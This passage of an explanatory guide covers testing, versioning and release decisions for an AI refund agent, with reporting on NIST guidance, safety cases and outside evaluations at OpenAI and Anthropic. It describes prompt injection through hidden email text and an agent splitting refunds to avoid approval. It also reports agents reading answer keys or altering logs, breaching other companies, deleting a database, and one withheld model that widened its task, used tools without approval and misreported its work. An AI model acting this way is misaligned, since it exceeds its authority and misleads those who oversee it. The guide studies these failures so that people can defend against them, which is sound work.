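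NIST, NSA and CISA also want developers to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which ordinary software doesn't look for.

The practices apply to control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator has in place to define the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

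T7, in which the agent splits a refund to avoid approval, fits the definition if the payments are large enough to be significant. Unauthorised financial transactions are among the document's examples. Since R1 makes the refund tool reject the second payment, the attempt would probably be a near-miss. The payment records would look normal, so the shop would learn of the attempt only from the rejected call.

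T3 doesn't fit when hidden text makes the agent pay, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, and here an adversary did. According to National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system without instruction. Whether an event is a control incident depends on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The shop's threat model separates attacks from uninstructed actions in much the same way.

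The distinction is harder to apply during an incident, when the team can see the payment but doesn't yet know the reason for it. The shop should respond to both the same way, by stopping the runs and keeping the evidence, and categorize the incident later. The definition also fits misconfigured tests poorly. If testers tell an agent to attack a simulated target and the target turns out to be real, the operator arguably instructed the attack.

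The sharpest criticism comes from the TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He also objects that leaving out prompt injection creates a blind spot, and that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts.

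He sells security services to the companies he is worried about. The charge is only partly fair, because Practice 8 has developers notify outsiders whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. But outsiders get little advice on protecting themselves, and notification can be slow. In his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time they hear about the incident.

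MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Together, the two parts could cover T3 and T7. In the meantime, the shop can include T3 and T7 in its own incident plan.

### A threat model for the evaluation

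An evaluation has inputs, tools, credentials and people who can make mistakes, so it needs its own threat model. The practices partly meet this need. National Law Review reports that they include a structured risk assessment before an evaluation starts, and that the run should begin only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover many runs, which keeps the work manageable.

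The shop can reuse the four sources of harm from its first threat model, but the assets are different. They include the templates, the answer key and the result, because a false "met" can lead to a bad release.

| Source of harm | What could go wrong | Control | What goes in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | A thief obtains the templates and learns which attacks worked | Restricted storage for templates and transcripts | The access list |
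| Misusing insider | A developer near a deadline tunes the filter to the templates | A fresh set from people outside the team | Who saw which templates, and when |
| Honest error | The test mailbox is live, or some emails contain no attack | A trial message and a check of every template | The result of both checks |
| Uninstructed action | The agent reads the answer key or alters the log | Scoring on a machine that the agent can't reach | Blocked attempts to reach it |

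The ranking may also differ. Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to see what happens without them, as the shop does with the email filter in its second series, so an agent under test can be more dangerous than the one customers will use. If that series ran with live payment credentials by mistake, 300 successful attacks at 200 euros each would cost 60,000 euros, and the daily cap would limit the loss only if it was still on. The shop should treat "test credentials cannot move money" as a hard limit, give it a row in the matrix, and attempt a payment with the test credentials before every series.

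## Tying evidence to the version that is released

The matrix marks R8 as "met" for refund agent 1.1. Suppose a week later, an employee adds a line to the policy page telling the agent to give regular customers the benefit of the doubt. The version number stays at 1.1 because nobody thinks of the policy page as software. But a thief who poses as a regular customer may now have a better chance of succeeding. The 300 clean attempts don't measure how much better, because the agent had different instructions when it passed them.

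A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it, unless the shop has a reason to believe that a difference doesn't matter. An engineer can often tell whether a change to the refund tool matters by reading its code. Nobody can do the same for a language model, so the shop has to know exactly which configuration it tested and notice when any part of that configuration changes.

### What makes up a version

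Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, lists seven components that determine an agent's behaviour. For the refund agent, they look like this:

| Component | In the refund agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The harness and the tools | The shop's developers |
| Model version | The rented model | The supplier |
| Instructions | The policy page and the harness's own prompt | Two employees and the developers |
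| Retrieval settings | Which case notes and order fields the harness loads | The harness developer |
| Tool definitions | The description of each tool that the model reads | The harness developer |
| Runtime configuration | Model settings, time limits, the email filter's settings and the refund limits | Whoever runs the servers |
| Environment | Test or live systems, and the payment service behind them | Whoever runs the servers |

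A version number that tracks only the source code misses changes to the other six parts of the system. Azarang accepts that versioning the source code is enough when nothing else can change separately, such as when a team stores its prompts with the code, fixes the model version, retrieves nothing while the agent runs and never alters the tools. The shop could come closer to this by storing the policy page with the code, but the model would still be on the supplier's servers.

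### Names and digests

A name or version number is a label that somebody can attach to different content. A cryptographic digest is a short string that a program computes from the content itself. Changing one comma on the policy page changes its digest, and finding a second page with the same digest is practically impossible.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the model name "deepseek-chat" stayed available for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A shop that tested its agent in the first month and kept the same model name in its settings would have ended up with a very different agent from the one it tested.

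Labels inside a company can also be missing or wrong. In the case that prompted Azarang's study, a release pipeline approved an AI system using fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field. The same organisation's release list had every digest correct but the wrong release name twelve times in a row.

The shop should compute a separate digest for each component it controls, list them in one file, and compute a digest of that file. The file's digest identifies the whole configuration, and the separate digests show which part has changed. People can still call the release "version 1.1".

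A matching digest shows only that the recorded content is the same. The agent may still behave differently if something outside the record changes, such as the orders in the database.

### Four conditions for a release

Azarang regards a release as justifiable when four conditions hold:

1. **The same artifact.** The software package that goes live is the one the testers used, and they have compared digests rather than build numbers.
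2. **The same behavioural configuration.** The other components match too. Identical code with a new model meets the first condition and fails this one.
3. **Evidence from that configuration.** The results come from this version of the agent and not from an earlier one.
4. **An approval that covers it.** Someone entitled to approve the release has approved this version for this use, after seeing the evidence. If the executive signs on Monday and the test ends on Wednesday, the approval doesn't count.

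A test system has to differ from a live one, so the second condition can't require everything to match. Azarang therefore wants a written list of which items must match, such as instructions, tool interfaces and the model, and which may differ, such as the label "test" or "live".

The shop's live agent can't use the same payment service as in testing, because the test copy moves no money. R7 depends on the live service's rules, so the shop could let the address differ but require the settings to match. It should also try one small live refund to a second account of its own, which the service should reject.

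### What release platforms record

Azarang also surveyed the public documentation of 47 platforms to see whether they record enough to check these conditions. Companies use 20 of them to build and release software and 27 to serve models or run agents. For each platform, he graded four kinds of record as default, optional or absent.

| Recorded by default | Software release platforms (20) | Model and agent platforms (27) |
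|---|---|---|
| Digest of the released artifact | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the artifact came from | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of the behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 27 agent platforms offer a partial version of the last item as an option. By default, 16 give the configuration a fixed name or number. This is much better than having no identifier, but a numbered version can contain pointers to things that change. On Vercel, for example, a team's routing rules can switch the model behind a deployment that is supposed to be immutable.

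The zeros are probably close to right, but they were checked less independently than the design suggests. Azarang used Anthropic's Claude to grade every cell twice, the second time without sight of the first grades, so both rounds could share the same mistakes. The two rounds agreed on 43 of the 47 grades for the digest of the configuration, and the second was stricter on the other four. Documentation can also differ from what a platform does. The evidence archive was still private when he wrote the preprint, although he promised to release them together. One counterexample would refute the finding, and he plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

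In his second study, he examined how projects use the records they have, covering 30 public code repositories. He chose half of them because they use attestation, a signed statement that links a file's digest to the process that built it. All 15 declared such a link in their release process. Five had a complete chain that any outsider could check, two did not, and he couldn't judge the other eight.

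Seven of those eight published only source code on the release page. Their built files were presumably on package registries, which Azarang didn't examine. So the success rate is five of 15 if the unclear cases count and five of seven if they don't. He adopted the rule for leaving such cases undecided after the grading, which is reasonable but makes the split less certain. The two rounds of grading agreed on only 19 of the 30 repositories, though both found the same five complete chains.

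The study covers ordinary software releases, so it can't show how often agent builders lose track of a configuration. It does point to a mistake the shop could easily make, which is to store the digests in the evidence file but keep the released package where the reviewer can't open it.

### The model the shop can't inspect

The shop can compute digests for its own files but not for the rented model. Abraham and Bucknall, whose study Azarang cites as independent support, looked at what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release. They call a change silent if it affects what users see and the provider doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and date.

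All nine providers offer dated or numbered model versions, and seven publish safety measurements. Five document a version that customers can pin. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, but some of its figures come from other internal versions. No provider gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't connect that name to the version dated 7 August 2025 that customers can request. The host also matters because Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. A shop that tests its agent through one service and releases it through the other has changed the agent after testing it.

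A better link between the evidence and the released version is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a digest and keeps old deployments available, so a tester can return to the same one later. The digest doesn't cover the instructions and tools of an agent that calls the model from outside, so the shop would still have to record those.

One person did the scoring, although the second researcher checked the evidence. They used only public material, so a zero means that the public can't check the link. A provider may still have good internal records, and the shop can ask for them in its contract.

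### The evidence record

Each result needs a record that ties it to a configuration. The one for R8 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | R8, wording 1 |
| Configuration | Refund agent 1.1, with a digest for each component the shop controls |
| Model | The dated version that the supplier returned with each response; no digest available |
| Date | 2 to 3 November 2026 |
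| Test version | Second plan for R8, with digests of the 300 templates and the answer key |
| Raw logs | Every email, filter decision, tool call and payment record, with a digest of the archive |
| Grader | The payment comparison program, with its digest and the results of its trial on deliberate errors |
| Result | No wrong refunds in 300 attempts; upper bound 0.99% |
| Reviewer | A second tester, who scored 30 attempts again and got the same results |

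A file can't be recovered from its digest, so the shop also has to keep the files. To rescore the runs, a reviewer needs the logs, the answer key, the grading program, and the list of excluded runs with the reasons. To repeat the runs, a reviewer also needs the agent's files, a copy of the test database, and access to the same model. Once the supplier retires that model, nobody can repeat the runs, and reviewers can only rescore the existing logs.

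A large archive may still lack the evidence a reviewer needs. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that having logs means being able to answer questions about a decision. It cites three incidents in which coding agents took destructive actions, including deleting a database at Replit, a coding platform, in July 2025. The records showed what the agent did, but no single record showed who or what had authorised it. The paper's method for finding such gaps has so far been tested only for feasibility, mostly on 140 synthetic scenarios.

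The shop can check for this problem by picking one clean attempt and asking whether the filter removed the hostile text or the model read it and ignored it. If the log contains only the payment record, the shop can't tell, and when it replaces the filter, it won't know how many of the 300 passes depended on the old one.

### What each change reopens

The team should work out which rows of the matrix each type of change resets to "not tested" before it is under pressure to release.

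| Change | Rows that reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model: a new version, or the same one from another host | R2, R8 and every other row that depends on the model's judgement | The same email can lead to a different decision |
| Prompt: new wording on the policy page | R2, R8 and the same other rows | The model reads the page in every case |
| Tool: new code in the refund tool | R1, R6, R8 and R9; R7 too if the payment code changes | The tool enforces the limits and checks for a return, which is one of R8's controls |
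| Permission: a limit of 2,000 euros instead of 200 | R1 and R8 | The tool may now pay claims that the old limit blocked, and a 1% failure rate could cost 20 euros per hostile email instead of 2 |
| Data source: the agent starts reading carriers' delivery notes | R2 and R8, and the threat model's list of inputs | Outsiders gain another place to hide instructions |
| Test set: somebody finds a wrong answer in the key | R8 | The agent is the same, but the evidence has changed |

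Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar scheme for model providers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. The shop's rule has to be stricter about component changes, because a new line in a prompt can change who gets a refund.

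### A new model behind the same name

Suppose the supplier replaces the model overnight but keeps its name. The next morning, every digest the shop can compute still matches, and the agent is still called version 1.1. However, the threat model's assumption A4 includes a daily check of the model version the supplier reports, and this check shows a new date.

The evidence for R8 has lapsed, because all 300 attempts used the old model. R2 reopens as well. R7 stays "met" if the payment code and settings are unchanged, since it doesn't depend on the model. The shop can't inspect the payment company's code, but repeating the 40 or so direct calls takes so little effort that it's worth doing anyway.

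The daily check depends on the supplier's honesty and may miss a change to a filter or the servers. The shop can also send the same few emails every day and compare the tool calls. A sudden difference is a good reason to investigate. An unchanged result is weak reassurance, because a new model that fails on 3% of hostile emails still has a 54% chance of handling 20 of them without a failure.

Requesting a fixed, dated version is safer because the shop can test a new model before switching. This works until the supplier retires the old version. If the switch has already happened, the shop should send refund claims to employees until R8 has passed again.

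### How much to retest

Repeating every test after every change is the safest policy, but a shop that finds it too much work will start leaving changes out of the log. For R8, most of the work is writing 300 templates and calculating the correct refund for each. The shop already needs new templates after each fix to the filter, but it can reuse the old ones after a change of model if its contract stops the supplier from training on the shop's emails. Without that term, the supplier could train the new model on the templates, because they have all passed through its servers.

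R8's plan allows no failures, so testers can also reject a bad model quickly by stopping at the first one. If the true failure rate is 5%, that takes 20 attempts on average.

Partial retesting means repeating the tests only for the rows that a change reopens. Repeating part of the test for R8 wouldn't work, because 100 clean attempts are too few to support a 1% limit. The shop can't add the earlier 300 because they came from another configuration. The risk of partial retesting is that the table of changes is wrong and a row that seemed unaffected has failed without anyone noticing. A complete retest once or twice a year would show whether that happens.

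Medical device regulation offers a useful model for deciding this in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can have planned changes reviewed along with the device and then make them without a new submission. The plan describes each change, sets out how the manufacturer will test it and what result it must reach, and assesses the benefits and risks. Each change has to link to a specific test. The August 2025 edition keeps the same structure.

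Such a plan has fairly strict limits. Healthcare Dive reports an FDA example in which the manufacturer of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could use a plan to accept images from more types of camera, but would need a new application to offer the software directly to patients. If a change doesn't achieve the result set in advance, the manufacturer has departed from the plan and will probably need a new submission.

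Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same preset targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. The shop should copy the subgroup check, because a new model could meet its targets on average and still handle Dutch emails worse than the old one.

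A plan for the refund agent could be short:

| Planned change | Tests before release | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the supplier's model | R2, R8 and ordinary emails | The existing criteria, and no group of honest customers served worse than before |
| Clearer policy wording with the same amounts and deadlines | The same tests | The same |
| An update to the email filter | R8 with new templates, and ordinary emails | The same |

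A new tool, a higher limit or payment by instalments would fall outside the plan and need a new decision. The executive approves a numbered version of the plan. This approval satisfies Azarang's fourth condition for changes within the plan only if it explicitly covers them and the product owner confirms each result before release. No regulator will stop the product owner from interpreting the plan too broadly, so the reviewer should compare each change with the plan's wording.

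The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A provider that describes future changes in its original technical documentation can make them without a new conformity assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. This could matter to the shop if it adds the credit checks.

Even in medicine, most AI devices still lack a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. These plans also cover only foreseeable changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this as a serious limit for innovative devices, though it also reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes.

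The shop's supplier decides when the model changes, a problem most device manufacturers don't have. A plan helps only if the shop can delay a change until the tests are finished. Its contract should therefore guarantee a fixed model version and enough notice to run R2 and R8 in full before the supplier withdraws that version.

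## The release decision and outside review

The shop now has a threat model, a matrix and test results for one configuration. Somebody has to decide whether to release the agent, release it with limits or hold it back. The matrix rarely settles this, because some rows are nearly always still open on the day of the decision.

### The authorisation package

US federal agencies have an established procedure for this decision. Before an agency runs a computer system, a senior official must accept the risk in writing, based on an authorisation package. The parts of that package correspond closely to the shop's documents.

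| Part of the package | What it contains | The shop's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | What the system is, where its boundary runs and which controls it has | Threat model and the matrix's control column |
| Assessment plan | What the assessors will test, and how | Evaluation methodology |
| Assessment report | What they found, including controls that don't work | Test results and evidence |
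| Plan of action and milestones | Every open weakness, with the person responsible and a date | Every row that isn't met |

The official can authorise the system, authorise it on stated terms until a stated date, or refuse. The official has to be senior enough to answer for the consequences, and the agency can't hand the decision to a contractor. In the shop, the executive who answers for refunds makes the decision, not the product owner, who wants the launch.

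The list of open items is the part most worth copying, but setting due dates doesn't ensure that the items get fixed. Federal inspectors general have repeatedly found overdue items on these lists for systems that were still running. The shop should therefore decide beforehand what happens automatically when an item becomes overdue.

### Deciding on the refund agent

Suppose the shop has removed the extra line from the policy page, so the digests match the tested configuration again. The matrix lists R8 as "met", with an upper bound of 0.99%. Before the decision, a second tester sorts the 300 templates by the trick each one relies on. She finds only 30 tricks, each written in ten styles. If the correlation within each trick is 0.2, the bound rises to about 2.8%, and R8 goes back to "not met".

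The executive can compare the two figures in euros. If thieves send 500 hostile emails and each one wins at most one 200-euro refund, the expected loss is at most:

500 × 0.01 × 200 = 1,000 euros

500 × 0.028 × 200 = 2,800 euros

Both rates are upper bounds, so the real loss could be much lower. It could also be much higher, because the calculation assumes the tested emails are typical, and thieves will reuse whatever works. Without a daily cap, the loss could reach 100,000 euros if all 500 emails used a trick that never failed, although under R1 the thieves would need 500 paid orders.

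The table compares the shop's options. For the second-last row, assume that the employee catches nine wrong refunds in ten.

| Option | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 2.8% | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-euro limit only | Up to 1,000 euros | Up to 2,800 euros | None |
| Daily cap of 2,000 euros, all emails on one day | Up to 1,000 euros | Under 2,000 euros | Honest customers wait on busy days |
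| Daily cap of 2,000 euros, emails spread over ten days | Up to 1,000 euros | Up to 2,800 euros | The same |
| Employee approves every refund | Up to 100 euros | Up to 280 euros | About 1,800 euros a month |
| 50-euro limit per order | Up to 250 euros | Up to 700 euros | Employees handle the larger refunds |

The daily cap is meant to limit losses if a single attack works every time. It does almost nothing against a patient thief who takes less than the cap each day.

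The cost estimate for human approval assumes 40 refunds a day, three minutes per refund and wages of 30 euros an hour. If the 500 hostile emails arrive over a month, approval saves up to 2,520 euros at a 2.8% failure rate and up to 900 euros at 1%, so it could be worth its cost only at the higher rate. The saving disappears if a tired employee approves everything (T8).

With more test templates, the shop would know which column of the table to use, though they wouldn't prevent any wrong refunds. If the testers ran 84 different tricks ten times each and none succeeded, the bound would be back under 1% at the same assumed correlation.

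The 50-euro limit looks like the best choice for now. Even at 2.8%, the expected loss is below the 1,000 euros that R8's 1% limit implies. If the average refund is 30 euros, most honest customers won't notice the limit. The shop should also keep the daily cap, since it has little downside and covers the case the averages leave out.

This arithmetic doesn't cover T2, in which someone learns another customer's address, because that harm has no sensible price. The shop should have the email tool block any reply that contains a postal address from the database, and shouldn't release the agent until that check works.

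The list of open items then looks like this. R10 to R12 are new rows.

| Open row | Owner | Limit until it closes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| R6, the refund tool pays each refund once: not tested | Payments engineer | No release | Before release |
| R12, no reply contains a postal address: not tested | Harness developer | No release | Before release |
| R8, hostile emails: not met | Head of testing | 50 euros per order | 31 January 2027 |
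| R11, at most 20 approvals per employee per hour: not tested | Head of customer service | A manager checks the count daily | 31 January 2027 |
| R10, hostile conversations: not tested | Head of testing | An employee takes over after the customer's third email | 28 February 2027 |

R6 can't be deferred, because a timeout can happen without an attacker and the test takes an hour. If a later deadline is missed, the automatic refund limit drops to zero and every refund request goes to an employee. The extra work for the shop usually draws attention to the missed deadline.

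Lowering the limit changes the system, so the engineers have to repeat R1's direct calls at 50 euros. The testers should also rerun the ordinary emails, because the agent will now meet more refusals. The new hostile emails should be run against the 200-euro version, because that is the version a pass would allow.

Once R6 and R12 have passed, the executive can sign something like this:

Until 31 March 2027, refund agent 1.1 may answer emails about existing orders and automatically refund up to 50 euros per order and 2,000 euros a day. The executive accepts an expected loss of up to 700 euros for every 500 hostile emails, but any successful attack reopens the decision. The second tester would have waited for R10, and her reasons are in the file.

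### What a safety case adds

A compliance matrix with every row met doesn't show why those are the right rows or why 1% is low enough. A safety case provides that argument, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties it to a given context. An argument about emails and small refunds would no longer hold if credit checks were added.

The shop already has a short written argument for T3. A safety case is a similar argument for the whole agent. It starts from the claim that the agent is safe enough for the use the executive approved, and that claim depends on four smaller ones.

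| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the serious harms | The diagram, and two people's separate lists of threats | A serious threat that neither person listed |
| Code limits the damage when the model fails | Tests of R1, R7, R9 and R12 | A payment route that bypasses the refund tool |
| The failures that remain are rare and cheap enough | R8 and the expected-loss calculation | A trick that works repeatedly |
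| Somebody will notice if the first three claims are wrong | An employee checks the payments every morning | Wrong refunds that look normal in the payment list |

Writing this down shows that nobody has tested the morning check, though the shop has tested the refund tool thoroughly. The check doesn't appear in the matrix either. A tester could plant five wrong refunds in the list and count how many the employee finds.

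*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, by which it means that the systems pose no unacceptable risk. It doesn't cover companies, such as the shop, that build products on other developers' models. A one-page explanation is probably enough for a four-tool agent.

### When the file confirms a decision already taken

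The main weakness of a safety case is that a company can write one after it has already decided. The standard example is the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but it missed the dangers that led to the fire.

Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and the review found that the company didn't disclose those figures when it presented the work to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off anyway.

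The Nimrod case is uncomfortable for anyone who recommends lists of open items and independent reviewers, because the Nimrod had both. Its adviser did not press the point, and its customer did not ask how many hazards were still open.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, objected more generally in 2011 that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

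One of the three main replies from defenders of safety cases is independent challenge by someone who gains nothing from the release. The shop's second tester is an example, since the original testers had a clean result and no reason to look for repeated tricks. But QinetiQ shows that an independent title isn't enough. The reviewer also needs time, access to the raw files and the ability to report directly to the executive.

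Another reply is to record the counter-evidence, as the right-hand column of the safety case and the second tester's dissent do. This works only if somebody looks for real failures to put in that column, because a team can easily invent objections it knows how to answer.

The last is to fix the criteria in advance. Because R8's limit was already set, the shop couldn't decide afterwards that 2.8% had been the target all along. The executive still released the agent, but had to sign for a row marked "not met" and accept a lower refund limit in exchange.

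These replies are sensible, but they don't really answer Leveson's point about evidence. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, written closer to the people who run the system, and called "risk cases". A more practical test of any review process is whether a company has ever used it to cancel a release it wanted.

### Release rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

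Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The news came one day before the company's annual developers' conference. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI hoãn phát hành mô hình mới nhất* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

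The model was better than its predecessors at persisting with complex tasks, but in some tests it widened its task or used outside tools and services without the user's approval. It also didn't always report accurately what it had and hadn't done. At the shop, an agent with these faults might refund an order nobody asked about and then describe the case wrongly in its note.

This is good evidence that tests can stop a commercially valuable release, but weaker evidence about the criteria for release. OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke of "an extremely high bar" without giving a number, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set its threshold before it saw the results. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when a second embarrassment would have been unusually damaging.

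On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers who sign off on a training run. Under the guidelines, each reviewer should be able to veto the run, and the managers responsible for it should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically,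 similar to how the shop's refund limit drops to zero after a missed deadline.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines under which developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, attack their own sandboxes with models from the current run, and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

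OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced the later stages. A model starts in research, inside sandboxes without live internet access. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. It needs a safety review before each move. The shop could copy this by letting employees use the agent to draft refunds for two weeks before it deals with customers alone.

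It is less clear who can refuse. OpenAI's post says that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the group only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership can reject them. This is much weaker than the veto in the training guidelines. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so this may change.

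In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy instead relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make things worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument has some merit, and an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that the company would break. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, just as the shop's product owner could say that a rival already has an automatic refund agent. A pause is also most likely to matter when the race is close.

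Dropping the commitment didn't end pauses. Grande (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360 that on 30 November the leaders of both companies called for tighter rules and cited their own recent pauses in testing and release. Those pauses were voluntary, so the companies could choose not to pause next time.

### What outsiders can see

A customer who wants to check a release decision usually finds very little published information. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23.

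A newer arrangement puts outside assessors inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, because serious problems can arise during internal use, long before release, and many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had a stake in this conclusion because it hoped to do the work itself. But the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument, since it happened during the developer's own testing.

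The terms of the assessments announced in autumn 2026 differ a lot. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the arrangements at Anthropic. For OpenAI, the main sources are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length.

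| Assessor | Task and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
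| METR, at OpenAI | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the two have not settled the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert control | OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
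| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | No publication about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Studies the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the strongest position in the table because Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio's position is much weaker because Anthropic could refuse to let it publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

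OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

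Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer. Transluce describes the approval more mildly, as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Either way, a company that controls assessors' access can influence a review without editing the report.

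The most serious gap for a release decision, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. An assessor might judge a test excellent without learning whether anyone looked at the result before the model moved to the next stage. Transluce will see some safety-case documents, and a planned follow-up in early 2027 should cover how test results inform releases, but OpenAI and Transluce haven't settled the details.

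Several of Transluce's terms are still worth copying. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's board committee, which sits above management and can read the parts that the public can't.

The shop could hire an outside tester for three days on similar terms. The tester would choose which rows to examine, speak to the refund employees without a manager in the room, and send the report directly to the executive. The report would list any requests the shop refused.

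### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may eventually look more closely than any assessor. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out the two legal grounds in the complaint.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let agents into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is public nuisance, which requires harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social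 value.

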